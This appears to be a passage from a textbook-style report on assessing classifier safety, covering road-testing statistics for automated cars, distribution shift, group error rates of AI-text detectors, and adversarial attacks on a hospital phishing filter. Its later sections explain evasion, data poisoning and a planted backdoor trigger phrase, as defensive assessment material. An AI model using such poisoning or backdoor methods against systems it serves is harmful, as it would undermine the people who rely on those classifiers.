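One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far an automated car would have to drive without a fatal accident to show that it is as safe as a human driver. For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is already 90% confident before any road test that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough.

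Pessimistic assumptions about everything else make the calculation simple. Zhao and colleagues assume that the car either only just meets the goal or is barely worse than a human driver, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence only has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence 81 times stronger, which takes 476 million miles, more than the classical method requires.

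For the same reason, the argument depends on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can check thoroughly by other means. A rule in the hospital's mail server that blocks a dangerous type of attachment could serve a similar purpose. Engineers can check much less of a neural network, and an assessor who is 90% confident in one because the vendor seems competent avoids 206 million miles of driving by assuming most of what the driving was meant to show.

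Measuring the factors separately also saves testing. Suppose a road has one obstacle every 1,000 kilometres and the car hits one in 10,000, so it has a collision every ten million kilometres. Confirming this directly would take 30 million kilometres without a collision. Engineers could instead count the obstacles on ordinary roads and have the car approach 30,000 of them on a track, which is a lot of work but possible. They would then have to show that the track obstacles are like those on the road.

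In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years and thought its basic message still held. They said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers was correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

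### When the mail differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the test messages resemble the ones the filter will receive in use. Engineers call the mix and frequency of inputs in actual use the operational profile. Suppose the filter misses 30% of phishing messages in Polish and 1.13% of the rest. A test in which 3% of the phishing is in Polish would correctly measure an overall miss rate of 2%. At a hospital where 20% of the phishing is in Polish, the same filter would miss 6.9% of phishing messages.

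If the hospital knows its own mix of messages and the miss rate for each kind, it can correct the overall rate by reweighting, as in this example. But this corrects only for differences the hospital has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to predict reliability in one from tests in the other.

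Zhao and colleagues estimate how much extra testing such a doubt requires. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident, enough to show that it is as safe there as a human driver, and the company wants to use it in another city. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car needs no further testing. One who is 99% confident should ask for about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% confident should ask for about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the old city. A company that updates its cars every few weeks could therefore spend most of its time on further testing.

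Even at a single site, the inputs change over time. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and categories does not. An increase in messages with QR codes at the hospital would be an example. In concept drift, that relation changes. If the hospital hires an outside payroll company, a message about salaries from an unfamiliar address may be legitimate, although the same message would have been phishing the year before. Domain shift involves both kinds of change, as might happen if the hospital's vendor sold the filter to a bank in another country.

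Engineers can test for some shifts before they happen. Sikar and colleagues distorted 10,000 images of handwritten digits in 12 ways, including blur, fog and snow, at ten strengths each. They then used the network's outputs to build a matrix estimating which digits it was most likely to confuse. The matrix can help an assessor decide which confusions to examine, but it can't supply the error rate $m$, because the values for each digit always add up to one, however many errors the network makes. Artificial tests like this one also don't show how often fog or snow will occur.

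A classifier can perform much worse in use than it did in development. Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with record systems, built a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. It scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported to its customers.

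A change in patients is at most part of the explanation, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis and its starting time differently. Counting warnings that arrive after a doctor has begun treatment can also affect a model's measured performance. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe the old model, but they are still a good reason for a hospital to test a classifier on its own records before relying on the vendor's results.

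### Error rates for different groups

Even when the test matches the real mail perfectly, the miss rate for one kind of message can be much higher than the overall rate. At the hospital, 15 of the 500 phishing messages a day, or 3%, are in Polish. The filter misses 30% of those, or 4.5 a day, and 5.5 of the other 485. These add up to the ten daily misses and the overall rate of 2%. Polish messages therefore account for 45% of the misses, and an employee who receives mail in Polish is at far greater risk than one would expect from the overall rate.

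The hospital could easily overlook this, because a test on 500 phishing messages would include only about 15 in Polish. If the filter missed four of them, the 95% interval for the Polish miss rate would run from 8% to 55%. To measure the rate properly, the hospital has to collect extra Polish messages. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because someone who divides the test messages into 20 groups will probably find one with an unusual miss rate even if the filter's true miss rate is the same for all of them.

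Detectors of AI-written text have become a standard example of error rates that differ between groups. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but classified the American essays almost perfectly, so an average error rate across both sets would not have been accurate for either group.

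Liang and colleagues also tested whether limited vocabulary could explain the errors. Many detectors are more likely to flag text if a language model can easily predict its wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with richer vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified their vocabulary. This is fairly strong evidence that the wording caused many of the errors, since the essays' original writers were the same in both versions.

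Others have questioned how widely this result applies. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that the dataset was small and cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is plausible that short texts give a detector too little information.

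Newer tests suggest that the problem is real but depends heavily on the detector. Stowe et al. (2026) compared how 16 detectors treated student essays by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. Pindrop, the company behind the study, works on detection itself. It says that most of the systems flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers'. The effect was usually small, much smaller than in the 2023 result, so it would now be a mistake to assume that every detector wrongly flags half of foreign students' essays.

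Differences between detectors can be larger than differences between groups. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022, when hardly any could have involved a modern language model. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0.0% with one detector to 100.0% with another. The study also compared each manuscript with a version professionally edited by a native speaker. Editing made some detectors more likely to flag a manuscript and others less likely, so polishing one's English does not reliably prevent a false flag.

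Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their figures don't measure bias between the two groups. One of them also works for the company that did the editing. Still, neither limitation easily explains a range from 0% to 100% on the same documents. A low false positive rate doesn't make a detector useful by itself, since a detector that never flags anything has a rate of zero. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) of four detectors, each allowed to flag at most 0.5% of human writing. Only one, a commercial product, could still detect AI text under that limit.

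A school therefore needs error rates for the product it uses, at the threshold it uses, on essays of the length its students write, and can't take them from a study of "AI detectors" in general. It also needs separate rates for the students who are most likely to suffer from a false accusation.

### When an error meets no hazard

Many errors cause no harm, although higher error rates have so far meant more of it. A car that briefly fails to detect the vehicle ahead is in no danger if that vehicle is 200 metres away and moving at the same speed. Engineers say the harmless situation masks the error. The acceptable rate of perception errors can therefore be much higher than the acceptable rate of accidents.

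Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), from Intel and City, University of London, estimated the effect of masking in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways and counted a hazard whenever one vehicle could hit another within five seconds under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. At speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, a typical hazard lasted about four seconds, and a new one began about 18 seconds after the previous one ended. At that rate, a car would meet about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving.

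In the model, a car that overlooks a hazard usually notices it a moment later, and only one or two in 10,000 of these late reactions end in an accident. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, or about 150 over the whole period, its chance of an accident in that time is almost 2%. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the chance is 8%, or about one accident in 110,000 hours. The car then overlooks a hazard about every 12 hours but still just meets Popov and colleagues' target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours.

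This may make the task sound easier than it is. Popov and colleagues cite estimates that good perception systems detect only 80% to 99% of objects, so overlooking one hazard in 10,000 would already be a hundred times better than the best of these. They also had no suitable data on how often a late reaction ends in an accident, so they assumed a probability. If the true probability were ten times higher, overlooked hazards would cause about ten times as many accidents.

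The results above also assume that the car never has an accident when it recognises a hazard in time. When the researchers allowed one accident in a million such cases, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours rose above 80%, because the car meets so many hazards that a tiny risk in each one adds up. Better perception would prevent few of these accidents, since most would follow hazards the car had recognised in time.

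Masking also works less well if errors and hazards tend to occur together. Heavy rain makes it harder for a camera to detect the vehicle ahead and harder for the car to stop. A miss rate averaged over all weather would then understate the rate during hazards, so engineers need to measure it under those conditions.

At the hospital, the 3% of missed messages that lead to a loss already reflects the protection from cautious staff and the second login step. That protection can weaken while the filter stays the same. If thieves started asking for the login code as well as the password, and the share rose to 9%, the hospital would have about 330 losses a year at the same miss rate.

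## How an attack on a classifier is described and tested

An assessor testing a classifier against attack has to start with a threat model, which states what the attacker covered by the assessment wants, knows and can do. For example, a hospital's phishing filter may stop a thief who has never heard of it but not one who owns a copy, because having a copy makes more attacks possible.

### Goal, knowledge and access

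*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three goals. In an attack on integrity, the attacker wants a wrong answer that suits them, such as an email filter classifying a phishing message as safe. In an attack on availability, the attacker wants to stop other people from using the system properly, for example by getting the filter to quarantine urgent mail. In an attack on privacy, the attacker wants to extract information about the model or its training data. An attacker who has extracted a working imitation of the filter can use it to prepare messages that pass.

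An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, including its training data, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but assessors still test against one who does because that is the worst case.

The NIST classification also lists what an attacker may be able to control or use: the training data, the model itself, the inputs in use, the source code, and queries to the finished model. A sixth entry covers a restriction, which is that some attackers can add training examples but can't choose their labels. Three attackers on the hospital's filter might look like this:

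| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | What he can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copy of the filter | Get his message delivered | How the copy scores any message | Unlimited trials on the copy | His own messages |
| Saboteur with a staff mailbox | Get legitimate mail quarantined | That the filter retrains on reported mail | The "report phishing" button | Training examples and their labels |
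| Dishonest employee of the vendor | Get marked messages delivered at will | Everything | The vendor's training system | Training data and model |

Assessors can easily be too optimistic when they fill in the knowledge column. An attacker who can't get the filter may train a stand-in on similar mail, alter his message until it passes the stand-in, and hope it passes the real filter too. Attacks often transfer because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection by training a model to imitate it. That was a demonstration, not a crime, but it makes "the attacker won't know how our filter works" a poor assumption for an assessment. Where the attacker can query the real model, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

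### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a classifier that is already trained. The thief with a copy of the filter is an example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data the classifier learns from.

Poisoning is harder to carry out because it requires some influence over training. Vassilev and colleagues give only a few documented cases. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting later malicious messages through. In another, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, which led to that family being misclassified. Both systems kept learning from new material that outsiders could supply. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor whether the filter retrains on incoming or reported mail, and who checks that mail first.

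Some poisoning makes a classifier less accurate on all kinds of input, which the operator will probably notice from the usual error rates. Targeted poisoning changes the classifier's answer for only a few chosen inputs and is much harder to notice.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker trains the classifier to respond to a trigger. In a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a category they chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for facial recognition.

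Suppose the vendor's dishonest employee has trained the hospital's filter to deliver any message that contains a certain odd phrase. The hospital tests the filter on 500 phishing messages, none of which contains the phrase, and finds the usual ten misses. The 2% miss rate and its confidence interval are correct, but they don't apply to the employee's own messages, all of which the filter will deliver. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

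### Attacks that aim at false alarms

An attacker may want to get past the classifier or to make it raise a false alarm. Someone who wanted a school evacuated could show a weapon detector a harmless object shaped like a gun.

In one of the earliest poisoning attacks on a spam filter, a 2008 experiment described by Vassilev and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter treated the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. For example, suppose the word "biopsy" appears in 40 legitimate training messages and no phishing messages. If an attacker gets 60 phishing messages containing the word into the training data, 60% of the messages with "biopsy" are now phishing, and the filter treats the word as evidence of phishing in any laboratory's mail.

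An attacker can also overload the people who review quarantined messages. The hospital's technician goes through about 590 a day. At 20 seconds each, that takes a little over three hours. If someone sends 3,000 harmless messages that look like phishing, and the filter quarantines them all, the work grows to about 20 hours. Precision falls from 83% to about 14%, and an urgent laboratory result may wait until the next day. The hospital might respond by raising the threshold or releasing messages in bulk, which could let real phishing through, as the attacker may have intended.

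The filter's miss rate stays at 2% throughout, so an assessment that measured only how much phishing gets past the filter would overlook the attack. The worksheet needs a separate line for the attack, with the reviewers' working hours as the target.

### When a reworded message is an attack

A spammer notices that nobody answers his message any more, so he changes some of the wording and sends it again. The new version gets past a hospital's spam filter. How the hospital should estimate the likelihood of such a failure depends on whether this was an attack on its classifier or an ordinary miss.

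One answer depends on intent. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) counts disguising common spam words and inserting words from legitimate mail as manipulation by an adversary. But the hospital can't know what the spammer intended, and he may have reworded the message only to make it more convincing to readers.

Defining attacks as only those inputs that someone has calculated, as researchers do, would leave out most of what real attackers seem to do. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing web page detector that sends pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to mislead the detector, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. These alterations were clearly deliberate. More sophisticated attacks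 may also have existed, because the sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely.

To estimate likelihood, it is more useful to ask whether the sender chooses his messages based on how the filter responds. Suppose the spammer writes 20 versions, each with a 2% chance of passing. If the chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one passes. If he never learns which one, writing 20 versions gains him nothing, and across many such senders the hospital will receive about 2% of the messages, as the filter's usual miss rate predicts. If he does learn which version passed, he can send it to everybody, like the thief with a copy of the filter.

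The hospital can count spammers who reword without feedback in its ordinary miss rate, and write an attack scenario for anyone who selects messages because they pass the filter. Some senders are hard to place in either group. For example, a large spam operation may learn from its results across thousands of organisations which wordings tend to get past filters in general. The hospital could measure the effect as a miss rate that rises slowly over months. It can reasonably treat such senders either way, as long as it doesn't count them twice.

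### Finding a change that works

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its true category and $f$ the classifier. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker is able and willing to make. An evasion attack succeeds if he finds

$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

Biggio and colleagues treat the attack as a search for the lowest score. Let $g$ be the classifier's score for "malicious" and $d$ the distance between the original $x$ and the altered version $x'$. The attacker looks for the $x'$ that minimizes $g(x')$ while keeping $d(x', x) \le d_{\max}$. He wants the lowest score, not just one below the threshold, because the defender could lower the threshold slightly and stop a message that only just passes.

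A simplified filter with two features shows how this works. Let $u$ be the number of words in a message that are typical of phishing and $v$ the number typical of the hospital's ordinary mail, with

$$z = 0.8u - 0.3v - 1.1.$$

The filter quarantines a message if $z$ is zero or more, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.5. The thief's message has $u = 5$ and $v = 1$, so $z = 2.6$ and the score is 0.93.

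Each suspicious word he removes lowers $z$ by 0.8, and each ordinary word he adds lowers it by 0.3. He has to keep two of the suspicious words because the message won't get anyone to type a password without them. If he removes the other three, $z$ falls to 0.2 and the filter still quarantines the message. Adding one ordinary word brings $z$ to −0.1, so the filter delivers the message after four changes. If he could only add words, he would need to add nine.

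The example also shows how to rule an attack out. Three changes can lower $z$ by at most $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, which is less than 2.6, so the hospital can know without trying any of them that no choice of three changes will get this message delivered. If four changes are allowed, the message can get past the filter.

Images have far more features, and small changes to each can add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to see. If he moves every number in the direction that lowers $z$, the total change is

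$$3{,}072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \approx 4.8,$$

enough to take a score from 0.92 to 0.08. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and $z$ typically moves by only about 0.09. A classifier can therefore cope well with dirt on the lens or a noisy camera and still fail against changes of the same size that someone has chosen.

The best direction is the same for every input to a linear classifier, but it varies between inputs to a neural network. The usual attack on a neural network therefore calculates which small change lowers the score fastest (the gradient), makes that change, and calculates again. If a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves back to the edge of the set. The search can get stuck where the score hardly changes in any direction, and the attack then fails, although a successful change may exist elsewhere in the set.

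### Pixels, programs and road signs

Researchers often let the attacker change every pixel a little, because the set of allowed changes is then easy to define and search. Few attackers outside the laboratory have the same options.

A malicious program or document must still do its damage after the attacker has altered it. Biggio and colleagues studied PDF files, where embedded objects are easy to add but hard to remove without corrupting the file. Their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file, so the attacker could raise the counts but not lower them. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and set each classifier to flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

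An attacker with full knowledge almost always got past the linear classifier by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with only 100 sample files and the classifier's outputs for them did nearly as well by training a substitute classifier. The neural network seemed much more resistant at first because its score was almost flat over large regions, which stalled the attacker's search. When the researchers changed the search to favour files resembling legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often. Someone who had tested only the first attack would have thought the network safer than it was.

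An attacker who writes email faces different limits from one who alters images. He can't change a word by 3%, and the message must still persuade its reader, but he can discard it and write a new one. A test that allows five changed words doesn't cover a complete rewrite. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work on network intrusion and phishing classifiers, which found that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs there because changing one feature forces changes in others.

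When the target is a physical object, the attacker usually can't edit the image, so he alters the object instead. The alteration has to work across different distances, angles, lighting and cameras. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on road signs, in work that Vassilev and colleagues summarise. They searched for alterations that would still mislead a classifier as the conditions changed, made them as black and white stickers, and stuck them on the signs. The stickers misled the classifier in various physical settings, so the weakness was not limited to image files. Stickers change a few parts of the image a great deal, so a limit on how much each pixel may change would exclude them.

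A test like this covers only the classifier, so an assessor also needs to know how many images in a row the car misclassifies as it approaches, and what the car does then. Tencent's security laboratory tested a whole vehicle. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) reports that marks such as three small circles on the road caused a Tesla on Autopilot to change into the opposing lane. This is closer to the harm than a misclassified image is, but one experiment can't show how reliably the marks would work on other roads.

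### An attack tree for the filter

An attack tree is a fault tree with the attacker's goal at the top. For the hospital's filter, a small one might be:

- **Goal: the filter delivers the thief's phishing message**
  - **Either** evade the finished filter, which requires all of:
    - a way to learn how the filter responds: a purchased copy, **or** a stand-in trained on similar mail, **or** trial messages to the hospital
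    - a version of the message that passes
    - enough of the original content left to fool a reader
  - **Or** poison the filter, which requires both:
    - mislabelled messages among those it learns from
    - retraining before anyone removes them
  - **Or** plant a backdoor, which requires both:
    - access to the vendor's training system
    - a message that contains the trigger

To get a scenario, the analyst picks one option at each "or" and keeps everything at each "and". This tree yields five scenarios: three kinds of evasion, one kind of poisoning and one backdoor. Each can have its own threat model. For example, the thief who sends trial messages has black-box knowledge, sees only whether someone responds, and can alter only his own mail.

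The tree also shows which scenarios a safeguard would affect. The hospital might notice a series of nearly identical trial messages and block their sender, but this wouldn't stop a thief who experiments on his own copy of the filter, since he needs to send only the finished message. Checking reported messages before the filter learns from them blocks the poisoning scenario but not the other four.

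Yamaguchi has a more elaborate version, which separates the machine learning part of an attack from conventional steps such as getting at the sign to put stickers on it. A scenario succeeds if at least one method of altering the input works and the attacker completes every conventional step. Its value is

$$\max_m (e_m q_m) \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k,$$

where $e_m$ is the measured rate at which method $m$ makes the classifier err, $q_m$ is a rating between 0 and 1 of how readily attackers could use that method, and each $p$ is the assumed chance of completing a conventional step. Weights for the different kinds of attacker then combine the scenarios into one figure. For an attack on the recognition of stop signs, the result was 0.0000539.

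Yamaguchi calls this an attack probability, though only the error rates in it were measured, in experiments on 50 test images. The analyst assigned the other values, including a rating of 0.9 for methods in a ready-made software library, 0.7 for other methods, and between 0.01 and 0.1 for each conventional step. In a scenario with two conventional steps, changing both from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the attack probability a hundredfold.

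The figures are more useful for comparing safeguards, since the same ratings apply before and after a safeguard is added. Yamaguchi tried adversarial training on a classifier of clothing and similar items. This means adding altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training examples. It stopped most attacks prepared on a stand-in model, but the total rose by half because one method that uses repeated queries became more successful. Limiting the number of queries cut the total to about a thirty-seventh. Even this comparison depends on the weights, which were based on the assumption that attackers would favour queries.

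### What robustness tests measure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the allowed set. For $n$ inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An input that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as 0, as long as the allowed set includes leaving it unchanged.

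Testers can't try every altered version of a picture, so they find upper and lower limits on robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier gets right under every allowed change. To find an upper limit, they attack each input and count how many the classifier still gets right. The true number may be lower because a better attack might fool the classifier on more inputs. To find a lower limit, they count the correctly classified inputs they can certify, which means proving that no allowed change alters the answer. The true number may be higher because some inputs that nobody could certify may still be safe. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, still gets 600 right under attack, and can be certified on 450, its robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

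Randomised smoothing is one way to certify answers from a large network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, more than half, get that label. Then the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

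where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. In practice the system estimates a cautious value of $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

The guarantee covers only changes of that kind and size. A black sticker over a white patch of 6 by 6 pixels changes 108 colour values by 1 each, so the change has a length of about 10.4, far above 0.64. Adding more noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. Formal verification instead works through the network's arithmetic to prove that the answer won't change, but Vassilev and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation and doesn't yet scale to large models.

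Testing by attack requires fewer resources and is more common, but it can mislead in the way the PDF experiment nearly did. A defence may make the score so flat or irregular that standard attacks fail to find changes that would still fool the classifier. In an adaptive test, the tester addresses this by studying the particular defence and designing an attack against it, as a determined attacker would. Vassilev and colleagues describe two such efforts, one of which bypassed 13 published defences and the other 10 methods for detecting altered inputs.

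Adaptive tests take skill and time, and two testers may get different results. *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* describes a public ranking of image classifiers that instead uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Outsiders can also submit adaptive tests. A fixed set makes results comparable, but developers may design defences to suit it. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) similarly notes that a model trained on the output of one attack can become resistant to that attack in particular.

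### Current results beside ordinary accuracy

In a ranking that RobustBench published around the end of 2020, an ordinary classifier with no defence correctly labelled 94.78% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Four published defences also scored below 2% under attack.

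Later models do much better, at a price. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with that of models built without regard to attack. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. The averages for the robust models in three of the tests were:

| Images | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
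|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of images correctly without attack and 75.28% under attack. An ordinary model classified 99.5% correctly without attack, so the robust model made about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody was attacking (6.4% compared with 0.5%). An organisation that rarely faces attackers could easily do more harm with the robust model than with the ordinary one.

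Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 7.6. Newer research has not removed the trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of ordinary accuracy and calls it common in adversarial training. Small networks are less accurate to begin with, so a loss matters more. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists one training method that gives a small network 81% accuracy without attack and 50% under attack.

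A robust accuracy figure also means little without the size of change the attack was allowed to make. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one method of training a small network gave robust accuracies from 47% to 11% on CIFAR-10, depending on which of four sizes the test used.

### From robust accuracy to risk

The best model classifies 75.28% of the test images correctly when an attacker uses AutoAttack's methods and can change every colour value by up to 8. It gets the other 24.7% wrong, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack. An attacker with better methods and the same limit on changes would do at least as well, so 24.7% is a lower bound on the error rate such an attacker can cause.

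This figure comes from a test in which someone attacks every image. People often misread it as a forecast that a quarter of inputs will fail, or as a 25% chance of a successful attack. If nobody attacks the classifier in use, its error rate on similar images will be 6.4%. A robustness test doesn't measure how often attackers will try.

A single attacker's chance of success may be higher or lower than one in four. If he can choose which picture to alter, and can check the result on a copy of the classifier, he will pick one that works and succeed nearly every time. If he has to alter a particular road sign, he may find no change that works. He may also be able to make changes that the test didn't allow, such as adding stickers, or be unable to make changes that it did allow.

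Suppose the vendor tells the hospital that its filter has a robust accuracy of 95% when an attacker changes up to five words. The hospital should ask what the simulated attacker knew, how many versions of each message he could try, and whether the testers designed their attack for this filter. Depending on the answers, the figure may apply to a thief who edits an old message. To assess the risk from a thief who writes a new message and tries it on his own copy of the filter, the hospital needs a different test, in which the simulated attacker can do both.

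## How likely an attack is

To turn the result of a robustness test into a risk, the hospital also has to estimate how often somebody will attack its filter. Let $A$ be the number of attempts in a year, $s$ the share of them that get past the filter, $h$ the share of those that lead to a loss, and $L$ the size of the loss. The expected loss per year is

$$A \times s \times h \times L.$$

The hospital expects six campaigns a year from thieves who target it and write their messages to get past its filter. It estimates that 40% of these get through and that staff act on 10% of those. It puts each loss at $2 million because the thieves write to people whose passwords open the most systems. That makes 0.24 losses a year, or about one every four years, at an average cost of $480,000 a year. The filter's ordinary misses cost slightly more, about $550,000 a year, but there are 3,650 of them, compared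 with the two or three targeted campaigns that get through.

The hospital could get the 40% from a realistic test of the filter and the 10% from an exercise with its staff, but no such test exists for the number of attempts. The expected loss falls to $80,000 if there is one campaign a year instead of six, and rises to $1.6 million if there are twenty. Testing the filter more thoroughly would not narrow that range.

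The hospital also has to use one unit throughout. If it counts each campaign as one attempt, the 40% must be the share of campaigns in which at least one message gets through, which may be much higher than the share of messages that get through. A thief who tries 1,000 versions on his own copy of the filter and sends the hospital only the best one has made one attempt, with a high chance of success.

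### Counting attempts

The hospital can start with its own records, but they can understate the threat. Suppose the staff notice a targeted campaign only when the filter stops it. Of six campaigns a year, they notice 3.6 on average. If the thieves improve and 80% of campaigns get through, the expected loss doubles to $960,000, but the staff notice only 1.2 campaigns a year, so the threat seems to have shrunk. Reports from employees who receive such messages and don't fall for them can reveal some of the campaigns the filter misses.

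A record with no attacks is also weak evidence. By the 3/n rule, three years without a targeted campaign would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average is below one a year. If the staff notice 60% of campaigns, the limit rises to 1.7 a year. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which is less plausible for attacks than for ordinary mail, because other thieves may soon copy a method that works.

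Losses are rarer than attempts, so a hospital needs even longer to learn anything from them. At six campaigns a year, the hospital still has a 38% chance of going four years without a loss. Hospitals can learn faster by pooling their records, but the pooled average will be too low for a hospital that thieves find especially attractive.

### What attackers have done

Researchers study attacks in which the attacker calculates the change that lowers a classifier's score fastest. To find out whether criminals use this method, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that involved such a calculation.

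Apruzzese and colleagues carried out the study of a commercial phishing page detector that Vassilev and colleagues summarise. They report that the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. (Vassilev and colleagues' figure of 4,600 may cover only part of these.) Most of the samples were unlike anything in the training data. The study's 100 deliberately altered pages used tricks that have been around for decades, including misspelt names.

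Later work on phishing pages found much the same. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They ran them through seven detectors, most of which compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages lacked the login form that one detector relied on for one of its steps. On others, the logo was missing or a different colour, and one page had Facebook's name in capitals.

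Some of these failures may not be attacks on a classifier. Researchers have published the code for the seven detectors. A thief who leaves out a logo may never have heard of any of them and may only have been in a hurry.

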